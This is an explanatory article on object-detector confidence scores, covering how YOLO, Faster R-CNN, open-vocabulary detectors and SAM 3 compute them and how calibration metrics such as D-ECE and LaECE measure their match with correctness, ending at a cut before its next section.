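# Confidence scores in object detectors: what they mean, how well they match correctness, and how they can be manipulated

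## What an object detector reports

An object detector is a computer vision system that finds things in a picture and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. It labels each box with a class name and usually a percentage, such as "person 93%", whereas an image classifier gives one label to the whole picture. The classes normally come from a fixed list that the developers chose before training, though some newer detectors accept a typed phrase instead.

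*Object Detection in Computer Vision* (Rahaman, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys about thirty years of the field and lists uses in self-driving cars, video surveillance, tumour detection, factory quality control and pest identification on farms. Other software usually takes the detector's output and uses it to count or track objects, raise an alarm or blur faces. That software often uses the confidence score of each box to decide whether to act on it.

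The percentage is the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by a hundred. A score of 93% often doesn't mean that the detection has a 93-in-100 chance of being right. Understanding why requires knowing what goes into a detection and what "right" means for a box.

### One photograph, start to finish

*Understand Object Detection*, a lesson from Ultralytics, the company that makes the widely used YOLO26 detector, works through a street photograph of a bus and four pedestrians. The left edge of the frame cuts off half of one pedestrian.

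*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that most detectors of the common grid-based kind share. A neural network first turns the image's pixels into visual features such as edges and textures. The detector then lays out a large set of candidate boxes, adjusts each one to fit more tightly around whatever is under it, and gives each box a score for every class on its list. Anything not on the list counts as background, so if the list contains only "person" and "dog", trees, fences and frisbees are all background, even when they are clearly visible.

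The number of candidates varies widely between designs. The first YOLO detector, presented in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), produced 98 boxes per image. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 candidates in Faster R-CNN, which picks out promising regions and then classifies them, and 163,206 in RetinaNet, which skips the first step. YOLO26 has two output paths (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The dense path outputs 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, that makes 672,000 class scores per image. The default path returns at most 300 detections.

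Nearly all of these candidates have to go. The detector discards the ones with low scores, and it needs some way to avoid reporting the same object several times (many detectors use a step called non-maximum suppression, which a later section explains). What remains is a short list. Each entry on it is a detection, and a detection has exactly three parts: a box, a class label and a confidence score. For the street photograph, with the cut-off set very low at 0.05, the list looks like this:

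| Class label | Confidence score | What the box covers |
|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.88 | the bus |
| person | 0.87 | a pedestrian |
| person | 0.86 | a pedestrian |
| person | 0.85 | a pedestrian |
| person | 0.65 | the pedestrian at the left edge |
| person | 0.18 | the same pedestrian again |
| stop sign | 0.12 | a road sign of another kind |
| handbag | 0.08 | a hand or shoe |
| skateboard | 0.07 | a hand or shoe |
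| handbag | 0.06 | a hand or shoe |

At the software's default cut-off of 0.25, a user would see only the top five rows.

### Correct, false and missed

To judge detections, evaluators compare them with reference boxes that people have drawn and labeled by hand on the test images. A detector's box almost never matches the hand-drawn one to the pixel, so evaluators measure the overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 when the boxes match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

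The larger of the two boxes on the half-visible pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and 318 high, an area of 19,080 pixels. The smaller is 40 by 271, an area of 10,840, and lies entirely inside the larger. Their intersection is therefore the smaller box and their union is the larger, so their IoU is 10,840 / 19,080, or about 0.57.

The usual IoU threshold is 0.5, which is fairly loose. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A correct detection, or true positive, must have the right class, reach the threshold with a real object, and not repeat an object that another detection has already matched. If the 0.65 box in the table is matched to the pedestrian, the smaller 0.18 "person" box is wrong under the last condition, even though it sits on a real person and has the right label.

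A detection that fails any of these conditions is a false detection. The table shows three kinds: a duplicate, a real sign with the wrong name, and boxes on hands and shoes where there is no handbag or skateboard. A correctly labeled box that fits too loosely would also be false. A missed object is a real object of a listed class for which the detector reports no correct detection.

The threshold for how closely a box must fit to count as correct is a convention, and changing it can change the result for a given box. Some benchmarks average results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, objects that a single threshold treats a barely passing box and a nearly perfect one as equally correct. The choice of threshold matters a lot for interpreting confidence scores, because "the chance that this detection is right"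 has no definite value until the threshold is set.

Lane also explains why ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, doesn't work for detection. It would have to count the places where the detector rightly reported nothing, and an image has no definite number of such places. Evaluators therefore use precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found.

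Suppose a scene contains 10 objects and a detector reports 8 detections, of which 6 are correct. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The detector made two false detections and missed four objects.

Both fractions depend on the operating threshold, the user-set confidence score below which the deployed detector discards a detection. The street photograph has five real objects, the bus and the four pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.10 the list has seven rows, so recall is 100% and precision is 71%. At 0.25 or 0.50 it has five rows and both figures are 100%. At 0.75 the detector also discards the half-visible pedestrian, so recall drops to 80% while precision stays at 100%. Most scenes have no such clear gap between the scores of correct and incorrect detections, so raising the threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall.

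No single threshold suits every detector, and a score of 0.5 from one is not interchangeable with a 0.5 from another. In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) searched for the best threshold for each class in three families of detectors and found that it varied significantly between classes and between detectors.

The threshold can also hide objects that the detector did locate. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, describe small objects whose boxes were correct but scored only 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09. A threshold of 0.3 deletes all three. Other objects drop out elsewhere along the way. Miller and colleagues looked inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet and identified five mechanisms:

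- no candidate box covers the object;
- the adjustment step drags a good box off it;
- the classifier takes it for another class;
- the classifier takes it for background;
- the removal of duplicates deletes the good box and keeps a poor one.

In most of these cases, the user sees no correct box. A missed object has no score, so the user sees no percentage that would reveal the miss. In *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023) give every miss a theoretical score of zero. They criticise the usual way of checking detector scores because it looks only at the detections that appeared.

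### What "person 93%" could mean

Even when a box appears, its percentage has at least three plausible readings. It could be the chance that a person is at that spot, the chance that "person" is the right label given that the box contains an object, or a measure of how well the box fits the object, with 93% meaning an almost perfect fit.

The score shown for the same box in the same photograph depends on which of the network's estimates the designers choose to include. Suppose a network estimates a 0.95 probability that a box contains an object, a 0.98 probability that the object is a person if there is one, and an IoU of 0.80 between the box and the object's true outline. A detector that reports only the second number shows "person 98%". One that multiplies the first two shows "person 93%", and one that multiplies all three shows "person 74%".

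Detectors differ in what their confidence scores combine. Redmon and colleagues designed the original YOLO score to reflect whether the box contains an object, whether the label is right and how well the box fits, so a low value could come from any of the three and the user couldn't tell which. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a score with only two parts, objectness (confidence that the box contains any object) multiplied by class probability. YOLO26 uses a single score for both the presence of an object and its class, with no separate objectness to inspect.

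*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that finds whatever a short phrase names. The model estimates whether the named thing appears anywhere in the image, multiplies each box's own score by that estimate, and then keeps detections that score 0.5 or above. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) notes that a low estimate for the image therefore suppresses every detection in it, including any box that matched well on its own.

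Other detectors that take typed phrases fit none of the three readings neatly, because their score comes from the similarity between a region of the image and the text. Soon and Hsieh tested one of them, GroundingDINO, by changing the words while keeping the image and the box fixed. Across eight kinds of object, replacing a specific name such as "a dog" with "an object" cut the average score from 0.403 to 0.194. These figures can't both be correct probabilities, because every dog is an object, so a box can't be less likely to hold an object than to hold a dog.

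So the percentage has no single meaning across detectors, and a user has to look up how a particular model computes it.

### Ranking and probability

A score can be useful without being a probability. If correct detections tend to score higher than false ones, the user can sort the list, pick a sensible threshold and get good results. In the street photograph, every correct detection scores at least 0.65 and every false one at most 0.18, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups. Ultralytics tells users of its own product that confidence "ranks boxes; it isn't a calibrated probability."

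Average precision, the field's standard measure, also depends only on how the detections are ranked. To calculate it, evaluators lower the threshold step by step from the top of the list, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Oksuz and colleagues observe that the scores could take any values, such as 0.01, and average precision would stay the same as long as the order did. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates this with two sets of identical boxes that have different scores but the same order, and so the same average precision.

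Halving all ten scores in the street photograph would give the bus 0.44 and the half-visible pedestrian 0.325. Average precision would stay the same because the order wouldn't change, but a program that keeps detections at 0.5 and above would now discard all ten. Carion and colleagues don't rely on average precision alone for this kind of reason. They write that it ignores whether scores are calibrated, which can make a model hard to use in practice, so their main benchmark counts only predictions above 0.5.

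A score equals a probability only if its value is right as well as its rank. Lane's example for classifiers is ten cases that all have a confidence of 0.7, seven of which turn out to be correct. The same test for a detector would take many detections scored near 0.7 and check whether about 70% of them were correct. A detector can score every correct detection above every incorrect one and still fail this test. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, therefore advises checking both the ranking and the values.

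One photograph isn't enough to show whether the scores are too low. The five detections above the default threshold have an average score of 0.82, and all five are correct. If each score were exactly the chance of being correct, and the detections were independent, all five would still be correct about 36% of the time.

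## How the confidence score is computed

The last layer of a detector's network outputs raw numbers, which a formula converts into the confidence percentage shown on screen. Families of detectors differ in both the formula and the target the numbers are trained towards. Both matter because even a formula written entirely in terms of probabilities may not produce a probability if training hasn't made its inputs into probabilities.

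### The original YOLO

Redmon and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it, and each cell predicts two boxes. For every box the network outputs four coordinates and a box confidence, defined as

box confidence = Pr(object) × IoU

Pr(object) is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, and IoU is the overlap between the predicted box and the hand-drawn one. During training, the target for the product Pr(object) × IoU is 0 where there is no object and the actual IoU where there is one. Once the detector is in use, there is no hand-drawn box, so the network has to estimate the product from the pixels.

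Each cell also outputs a probability for every class on the assumption that the cell does contain an object, written Pr(class | object). Multiplying the two gives the class score:

class score = Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

For example, a box might have a box confidence of 0.80, in a cell whose class probabilities are 0.70 for person, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for horse. The class scores are 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the detector reports "person 56%". The three scores add up to 0.80 rather than 1. The missing 0.20 combines uncertainty about whether an object is present with uncertainty about how well the box fits.

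That mixture makes a score of 0.5 hard to interpret. Suppose the class is certain. If there is a 50% chance that an object is present and the box would fit it perfectly, the score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If an object is certainly present but the box overlaps it with an IoU of only 0.5, the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the first kind of detection is correct half the time and the second kind is always correct. Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes the second kind always incorrect but doesn't affect the first.

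Ultralytics' glossary page *Detection Head* lists a separate objectness output for YOLOv1 through YOLOv5. In YOLOv5, the confidence score was objectness multiplied by class probability, according to the same glossary's *Confidence* page.

### Softmax and sigmoids

Detectors compute class probabilities from raw outputs called logits, which can be any real number. They use two main functions to convert logits to values between 0 and 1.

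Softmax makes the classes compete. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

softmax score of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Faster R-CNN picks out a few hundred regions of the image and classifies each one with softmax, which gives every class a score and makes the scores add up to 1. The classes include an extra one for "background". The percentage on the final box is the softmax score for the box's class. Doubt about whether there is an object at all raises the background score, so Faster R-CNN doesn't need to multiply by a separate objectness score.

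A sigmoid handles each class on its own:

sigmoid score of class i = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ))

Here there is usually no background class. If a candidate box contains nothing on the list, every class score should simply be low.

Suppose the network outputs 2 for person, 1 for dog and 0 for background. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11.

| | Raw output | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
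|---|---|---|---|
| person | 2 | 67% | 88% |
| dog | 1 | 24% | 73% |
| background | 0 | 9% | not used |
| total | | 100% | 161% |

If person and background were the only two options, softmax would give person the same score as sigmoid, 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 88%. Including dog lowers the softmax score to 67%. If the dog output rises from 1 to 2, the softmax score for person falls further to 47%, while its sigmoid score stays at 88%.

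These numbers only illustrate the formulas. A network trained with sigmoids would learn different raw outputs from one trained with softmax, so the example isn't evidence that sigmoid detectors are more overconfident.

Sigmoid scores need not be consistent with each other. This is useful when labels can overlap, as "vehicle" and "car" do. But for a box drawn around one animal, scores of 88% for person and 73% for dog can't both be right, because at least 61% of boxes with those scores would have to contain something that is both a person and a dog. Softmax prevents this contradiction by making the scores add up to 1, although they can still all be wrong.

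Current YOLO releases use the sigmoid formula and no longer have objectness. YOLO26 is the latest release from Ultralytics, which has announced a YOLO27 but not yet published it. In the company's published code for the final layers, each candidate has its box values and one logit per class, and the code applies a sigmoid to every logit. Nothing else multiplies the result. The confidence score is then

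confidence = the highest of the class scores

Both of YOLO26's output paths compute class scores this way, so a user who moves from YOLOv5 to YOLO26 and keeps the same threshold is applying it to a score that is computed differently.

### What training rewards

Training determines where scores fall within the range set by the formula. During training, a loss function compares each score with a label and returns a penalty, and the software adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. The standard loss for sigmoid scores is binary cross-entropy, which *YOLO26* (2026), a review of the YOLO family, lists among the losses of YOLOv10. For a score p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if the label is 0.

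In principle, this loss is lowest when the score matches the fraction of similar boxes that are correct. Suppose the network can't distinguish between 100 candidate boxes, 70 of which contain a person, so it has to give them all the same score. The average penalty is lowest at a score of 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. Carion and colleagues describe a case of this from building SAM 3. When a phrase had two meanings and about half the training data followed each, the penalty was lowest when the model returned both interpretations at 50%. This gave users conflicting and sometimes overlapping results, so the researchers added a component that picks one interpretation.

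Real training departs from this ideal, partly because of the labels. A one-hot label has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other, however blurred or hidden the object is. The argument about the 100 boxes works only if the network can't tell them apart. A large network that goes through the same images many times can learn to recognise individual examples, and then training no longer keeps the score at 0.7. For a box labelled 1, the penalty is 0.105 at a score of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. A sigmoid never reaches 1, so training can always reduce the penalty a little by making the logits bigger. The network makes more mistakes on new images than on the memorised ones, but its logits are still big on those too. Modern deep networks tend to score above their real hit rate, as Ultralytics notes. A later section gives the measurements for detectors.

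A candidate can also be labeled 1 even if its box would not count as a correct detection. On YOLO26's dense output path, Jocher and colleagues treat up to ten candidates per object as positive examples, because this gives the network more to learn from. If the detector reported all ten, an evaluator would accept one and count the other nine as duplicates. The class scores on that path are therefore trained to predict whether a candidate belongs to a person, for example, which is an easier condition to meet than being a correct detection. The other path uses a single positive candidate per object, much as the DETR family of detectors does.

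Almost all the training targets come from background. The street photograph from the previous section has five objects, so the dense path has at most 50 positive labels among 672,000 class scores, and all the others have a target of 0. Redmon and colleagues ran into the same imbalance in 2015. The empty cells pushed confidence scores towards zero, often outweighed the effect of cells with objects, and could make training break down early.

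Cross-entropy can give accurate scores even when objects are rare. If one candidate in 10,000 contains a person, then 0.0001 is the right score for a candidate about which nothing else is known. Ultralytics' code starts training with similarly low scores. With 80 classes, it sets the initial class scores to about 1 in 100,000 on the finest grid and 1 in 6,400 on the coarsest, as if five objects were spread evenly over all the cells and classes. Scores are distorted mostly by the methods used to keep background from dominating training, because these methods change which score has the lowest penalty.

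The remedy of Redmon and colleagues was to halve the weight of confidence errors on boxes without objects. They used squared error rather than cross-entropy, and squared error is lowest when the score equals the average target. Consider candidates that contain an object half the time and have an IoU of 0.8 when they do. The average target is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is just what the formula Pr(object) × IoU calls for. With background at half weight, the best score becomes

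(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.53

So even a perfectly trained network would give these boxes 53% instead of 40%.

Many later detectors use focal loss, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Focal Loss*, write in its simple form as

focal loss = −(1 − pₜ)^γ × ln(pₜ)

where pₜ is the score p if the label is 1 and 1 − p if the label is 0. Without the first factor this is ordinary cross-entropy. The first factor shrinks the penalty on examples that the network already gets right, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly. With γ = 2, take 100,000 background boxes that each score 0.01 and one real object that scores only 0.1. Under cross-entropy the background contributes a total penalty of about 1,005 and the object 2.3, so the object hardly matters. Under focal loss the background contributes 0.10 and the object 1.87.

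This solves the imbalance but makes the scores less accurate as probabilities. For candidates that contain the object 90% of the time, the score with the lowest average focal loss (with γ = 2) is about 0.69. For candidates that contain it 10% of the time, it is about 0.31. RetinaNet's usual settings also weight objects by 0.25 and background by 0.75, which lowers the 0.69 to 0.60. Focal loss therefore pulls scores towards the middle, while memorising one-hot labels pushes them towards 0 and 1. Only measurement can show which effect is stronger in a given detector.

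### Scores trained to match the fit of the box

A one-hot label ignores how well a box fits, so a candidate that barely covers a person and one that outlines them neatly can both get a target of 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *VarifocalNet*, tested how much this costs. They took a version of FCOS, a detector that multiplies its class score by a "centerness" score (how close the predicting point is to the middle of the object). Its average precision on COCO was 39.2 out of 100. They then swapped some of its outputs for the true values, before the step that removes duplicates:

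| What they replaced with the truth | Average precision |
|---|---|
| nothing | 39.2 |
| centerness score | 41.1 |
| centerness score, replaced by the true IoU | 43.5 |
| class score set to 1 for the true class, centerness not used | 43.1 |
| the boxes themselves, centerness not used | 56.1 |
| class score set to the true IoU for the true class, centerness not used | 74.7 |

The last row uses the detector's own boxes, so good boxes for most objects were already among the candidates, but the scores did not rank them highest. Knowing the true class accounts for only a small part of the gain, since setting its score to 1 gave 43.1. No real detector can look up the true IoU, so 74.7 is a ceiling for this approach and is weak evidence of what training can achieve.

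Li and colleagues found another problem with detectors that estimate fit separately and multiply it into the final score. Developers usually train the fit estimate only on candidates that contain objects, so its values for background are uncontrolled. Li and colleagues show patches of plain background with a predicted IoU above 0.9. An estimate that high can give a false detection a higher final score than a real one.

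Both groups arrived at the same solution, which is to drop the separate estimate and change the target of the class score:

- for the true class, the target is the IoU between the predicted box and the hand-drawn one;
- for every other class, and for all classes on background, the target is 0.

If a candidate's box overlaps a person with an IoU of 0.8, its targets are 0.8 for person and 0 for everything else. Focal loss accepts only labels of 0 or 1, so Li and colleagues extended it to targets in between. For a score σ and a target y, their quality focal loss is

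−|y − σ|^β × ((1 − y) × ln(1 − σ) + y × ln(σ))

The penalty is lowest when σ equals y, and the first factor shrinks toward zero as the score approaches its target. Setting β = 2 gave the best results. Zhang and colleagues' varifocal loss shrinks only the penalties on background, because examples with objects are too rare to waste. It also gives more weight to objects whose boxes fit well.

The practical gains were much smaller than the ceiling. On one detector, Li and colleagues measured an average precision of 39.2 with a centerness score, 39.6 with a separate IoU estimate and 39.9 with the combined score. The full VarifocalNet, which also refines the boxes, improved on its baseline by about 2 points.

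These designs make the percentage ambiguous again, as it was in the original YOLO. When an object is certain to be a person and the predicted box has an IoU of 0.8, the ideal output is "person 80%". At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, every such detection counts as correct. A detector of this kind that matched its training targets exactly would therefore look underconfident to anyone who read its scores as the chance of a correct detection.

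### Scoring a box against a phrase

Open-vocabulary detectors take a typed phrase, or prompt, in place of a fixed class list. YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, shows how the score can work. A text encoder turns the phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. The detector produces an embedding of the same length for each location in the image. Jocher and colleagues give the logit as, in simplified notation,

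logit = e^τ × (image embedding · text embedding) + b

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is large when the lists point in similar directions. The scale e^τ and the shift b are learned in training, and b starts at −10 so that almost everything scores near zero at first. A sigmoid then turns the logit into a confidence score.

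Changing the wording of a prompt can change the score even when the image embedding stays the same. Suppose the scale is 1 and b is still −10 (invented values, for simplicity). If the inner product with "dog" is 12, the logit is 2 and the score is 88%. If the inner product with "pet" at the same location is 9, the logit is −1 and the score is 27%. In an ordinary detector, the numbers that represent "dog" are fixed after training, but here they depend on the user's prompt.

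Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, studied this sensitivity in four open-vocabulary detectors used to find the flowers and pods of cowpea plants. They write that the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another, and that neither value has a consistent interpretation as a probability. They don't name the detector or the prompts behind these figures, which are therefore better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

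The researchers also varied the phrase "a flower" in 39 ways, changing one feature at a time, and tested the results on 500 computer-generated images and 268 real photographs. Dropping the word "a" raised Grounding DINO's average precision on the generated images from 0.151 to 0.288. On the real photographs, OWLv2's average precision rose from about 0.001 with "a flower" to 0.350 with "a closed bud". Average precision depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so the wording must have changed which boxes ranked highest. However, the researchers warn that in real use "a closed bud" would also pick up undeveloped flowers and small green parts of the plant.

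They also found that the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall was 0.41 for SAM 3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO World and 0.10 for OWLv2. They report that a fixed threshold of 0.5 would keep most of SAM 3's detections but remove nearly all of those from OWLv2 and YOLO World.

Adding an empty phrase to YOLO World's list of prompts greatly reduced its false detections. Many weak matches, such as leaf edges, were matched to the empty phrase instead of the real one, much as a softmax classifier can assign them to its background class.

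### SAM 3's presence score

Carion and colleagues call SAM 3's image-wide estimate the presence score. They gave it an output of its own because recognising a thing often takes context from the whole image, while placing a box is a local task, and making each candidate do both harms the result. Written as probabilities, the final score is

Pr(candidate matches phrase) = Pr(candidate matches | thing is in the image) × Pr(thing is in the image)

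All the candidates in an image (200 by default) share the second factor, the presence score. If the presence score is 0.6 and a candidate's own score is 0.8, the final score is 0.48, just below the model's cut-off of 0.5. Someone who already knows the object is present and only wants to count instances of it can set the presence score to 1, which raises the same candidate's final score to 0.8.

The equation is an ordinary rule of probability, and the training follows it closely. The researchers train the presence score on every image and phrase, using binary cross-entropy and a label for whether the image contains the thing. They train the candidates' own scores only on images that do contain it, so those scores have no trained meaning when the thing is absent. A candidate's own score could be 0.9 for "dog" on an image with no dog, and only a low presence score would stop the model from reporting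 one. This method scored 54.0 on the researchers' main benchmark, against 52.2 when they also trained the candidates' scores on images without the thing. Training the product of the two scores directly did slightly better, at 54.9, but they preferred to keep the two parts separable.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested how dependable that safeguard is. They edited photographs so that an object stayed in place but something about it became misleading, then prompted the models with the wrong name. Their benchmark has 2,146 such cases, each approved by at least two of three human reviewers. SAM 3 accepted the wrong name, with a presence score of 0.5 or more, in 21.2% of them. The rate was 10.3% when the edit changed the object's surface (a suitcase painted in a giraffe pattern) and 7.9% when it changed the surroundings (a teddy bear placed in snow, with the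 prompt "polar bear"). It was 66.3% when the edit changed what the object was made of (an airplane shape formed out of cloud, with the prompt "real airplane").

These pictures are deliberately odd, so the figures aren't an error rate for everyday photographs, but they do show that the presence score can respond strongly to shape alone. Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, check SAM 3's results. With this check, acceptance of wrong names fell to 29.2% for changed materials but rose from 7.9% to 12.0% for changed surroundings.

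## What it means for a score to match the chance of being right

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence equals its hit rate at every level of confidence. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, write the condition as

Pr(predicted class is the true class | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The condition applies to groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. As Lane points out, one prediction scored 0.7 will always be off by 0.3 or 0.7.

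Most tests of calibration cover only the class with the highest score. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) lists this as a shortcoming, because the other scores can be wrong without affecting the result. A classifier that gives a set of pictures "dog 70%, wolf 29%" passes if 70% of them show dogs, even if only 5% show wolves. Detectors usually report only the top class, so their users can check calibration only for that class's score.

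### From classifiers to detectors

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, carried the definition over to detectors. Of 100 detections that each score 0.9, 90 should be correct at the chosen IoU threshold. In symbols:

Pr(detection is correct | score = p, class, box position and size) = p

Much later work conditions only on the score, which is a weaker requirement. The difference matters for subgroups of detections, discussed below.

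The left-hand side is precision, which replaces the accuracy used for classifiers because nobody can count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) notes that an evaluation limited to correct and false detections therefore ignores all the network's predictions about background.

Calibration also leaves out missed objects. Küppers and colleagues considered calibrating against recall, but concluded that this is impossible from the detector's output alone, because missed objects have no scores. Suppose a street has 100 pedestrians and a detector reports ten, each with a score of 0.9, and nine of the ten are correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated even though it missed 91 pedestrians.

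Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) argue in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that a self-driving car needs to know how likely the road ahead is to be clear, which even a calibrated detector does not estimate. Their detector estimates the expected number of object centres, Λ, in any region of the image. Under their model, the chance of finding none is e^(−Λ). If Λ is 0.05 for a stretch of road, for example, there is about a 95% chance that no object is centred there. An object centred elsewhere could still extend into that stretch, so a second version of the estimate accounts for the sizes of the bounding boxes.

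### Measuring the gap

Few detections have a score of exactly 0.9, so evaluators group detections into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with its precision. A reliability diagram plots the results, with confidence along the bottom and precision up the side. For a calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the detector is overconfident in that bin, and a point above it means the detector is underconfident. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence rather than at the middle of the bin, because the scores may bunch at one end.

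The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. In its simplest form it is

D-ECE = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |average confidence − precision|

For example, suppose a detector makes 100 detections of one class. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of those are correct, for a precision of 0.75. Forty have an average confidence of 0.50, and 24 are correct, for a precision of 0.60. Then

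D-ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

The detector is overconfident at 0.90 and underconfident at 0.50. Because the formula uses absolute values, the two errors add up instead of cancelling, and the final number doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

D-ECE depends on the fit of the boxes only through the pass mark. In 2023, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, argued that two detectors with the same precision can place their boxes very differently, and that the score should reflect this. Their localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

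LaECE = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |average confidence − precision × average IoU|

LaECE uses 25 bins for each class and averages the results over the classes, so that common classes don't dominate. If the correct boxes in the example have an average IoU of 0.8, the targets become 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, and LaECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.188. The detections around 0.50 were underconfident under D-ECE and are now slightly overconfident.

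LaECE still gives a box that falls just short of the IoU threshold no credit at all. In 2024, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, illustrated this with two cars whose boxes had IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, LaECE has a target of zero for the second car, as if the detector had found nothing there. Their variant, LaECE0, lowers the threshold to zero:

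LaECE0 = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |average confidence − average IoU|

The average now includes every detection in the bin, and a box that matches no object counts as 0. The ideal scores for the two cars are then 0.74 and 0.48.

To continue the example, suppose ten of the 15 false detections around 0.90 and eight of the 16 around 0.50 overlap an object of the right class with an IoU of 0.4, while the rest match nothing. The three measures then give:

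| | Around 0.90 (60 detections) | Around 0.50 (40 detections) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target under D-ECE: precision | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.130 |
| Target under LaECE: precision × IoU of correct boxes | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.188 |
| Target under LaECE0: IoU of all boxes | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.164 |

Kuzucu and colleagues prefer LaECE0 because a score that tracks IoU carries more information than one that tracks only pass or fail. That is a good reason if downstream software uses how tightly a box fits. But someone who reads "person 80%" as an 80% chance that the detection is right needs a detector with a low D-ECE, because a score that matches the fit exactly can still understate that chance, as the previous section showed.

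### The choice of IoU threshold

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, put these definitions into one framework. They let the correctness of a detection be any rising function of its IoU, and call the detector calibrated if each score matches the average correctness of the detections that receive it. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold gives the definition behind D-ECE. Using the IoU itself requires the score to equal the fit. A ramp from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at a perfect fit could also be used, and would give the better of the two car boxes a correctness of 0.48. Which function is appropriate depends on what the score is for.

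D-ECE depends heavily on the threshold. When Küppers and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 0.75, the D-ECE of Faster R-CNN rose from 19.2% to 32.5%, although its boxes and scores had not changed. A stricter threshold can only lower precision, so it makes an overconfident detector look worse but can make an underconfident one look better. For example, if it turned four of the 24 correct detections with scores around 0.50 into false ones, that group's precision would be exactly 0.50 and its error would be zero.

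Popordanoska and colleagues averaged calibration error over several IoU thresholds instead of choosing one, as the COCO benchmark does for average precision. Kuzucu and colleagues object that this sets contradictory targets. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5, where its ideal score is 1, but false at 0.75, where its ideal score is 0. A score of s has errors of 1 − s and s at these thresholds, which average 0.5 whatever s is. Whole bins have the same problem. If a bin's precision is 0.8 at the looser threshold and 0.4 at the stricter one, every average score between 0.4 and 0.8 gives an averaged error of 0.2, so the measure can't distinguish a good score from a bad one in that range.

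A fixed IoU threshold is also much harder to meet for small objects. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied the detection of people in infrared drone images, where the median person is 12 pixels wide and 19 high. Shifting a box two pixels sideways and one pixel down leaves an IoU of 0.87 if the box is 32 by 96 pixels, which passes easily, but only 0.30 if it is 4 by 12 pixels, which fails.

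Their alternative treats each box as a blurred spot and measures the distance between the spots in pixels. Of the detections that fell below an IoU of 0.5 and had no other object competing for them, 83.8% passed under this measure with a threshold of 0.5, and 99.2% passed with a threshold of 0.3. So the alternative treats small boxes more evenly but still needs an arbitrary threshold. Researchers who work with three-dimensional boxes sometimes drop IoU as well. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre, and computes D-ECE and LaECE from that.

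### Which detections enter the calculation

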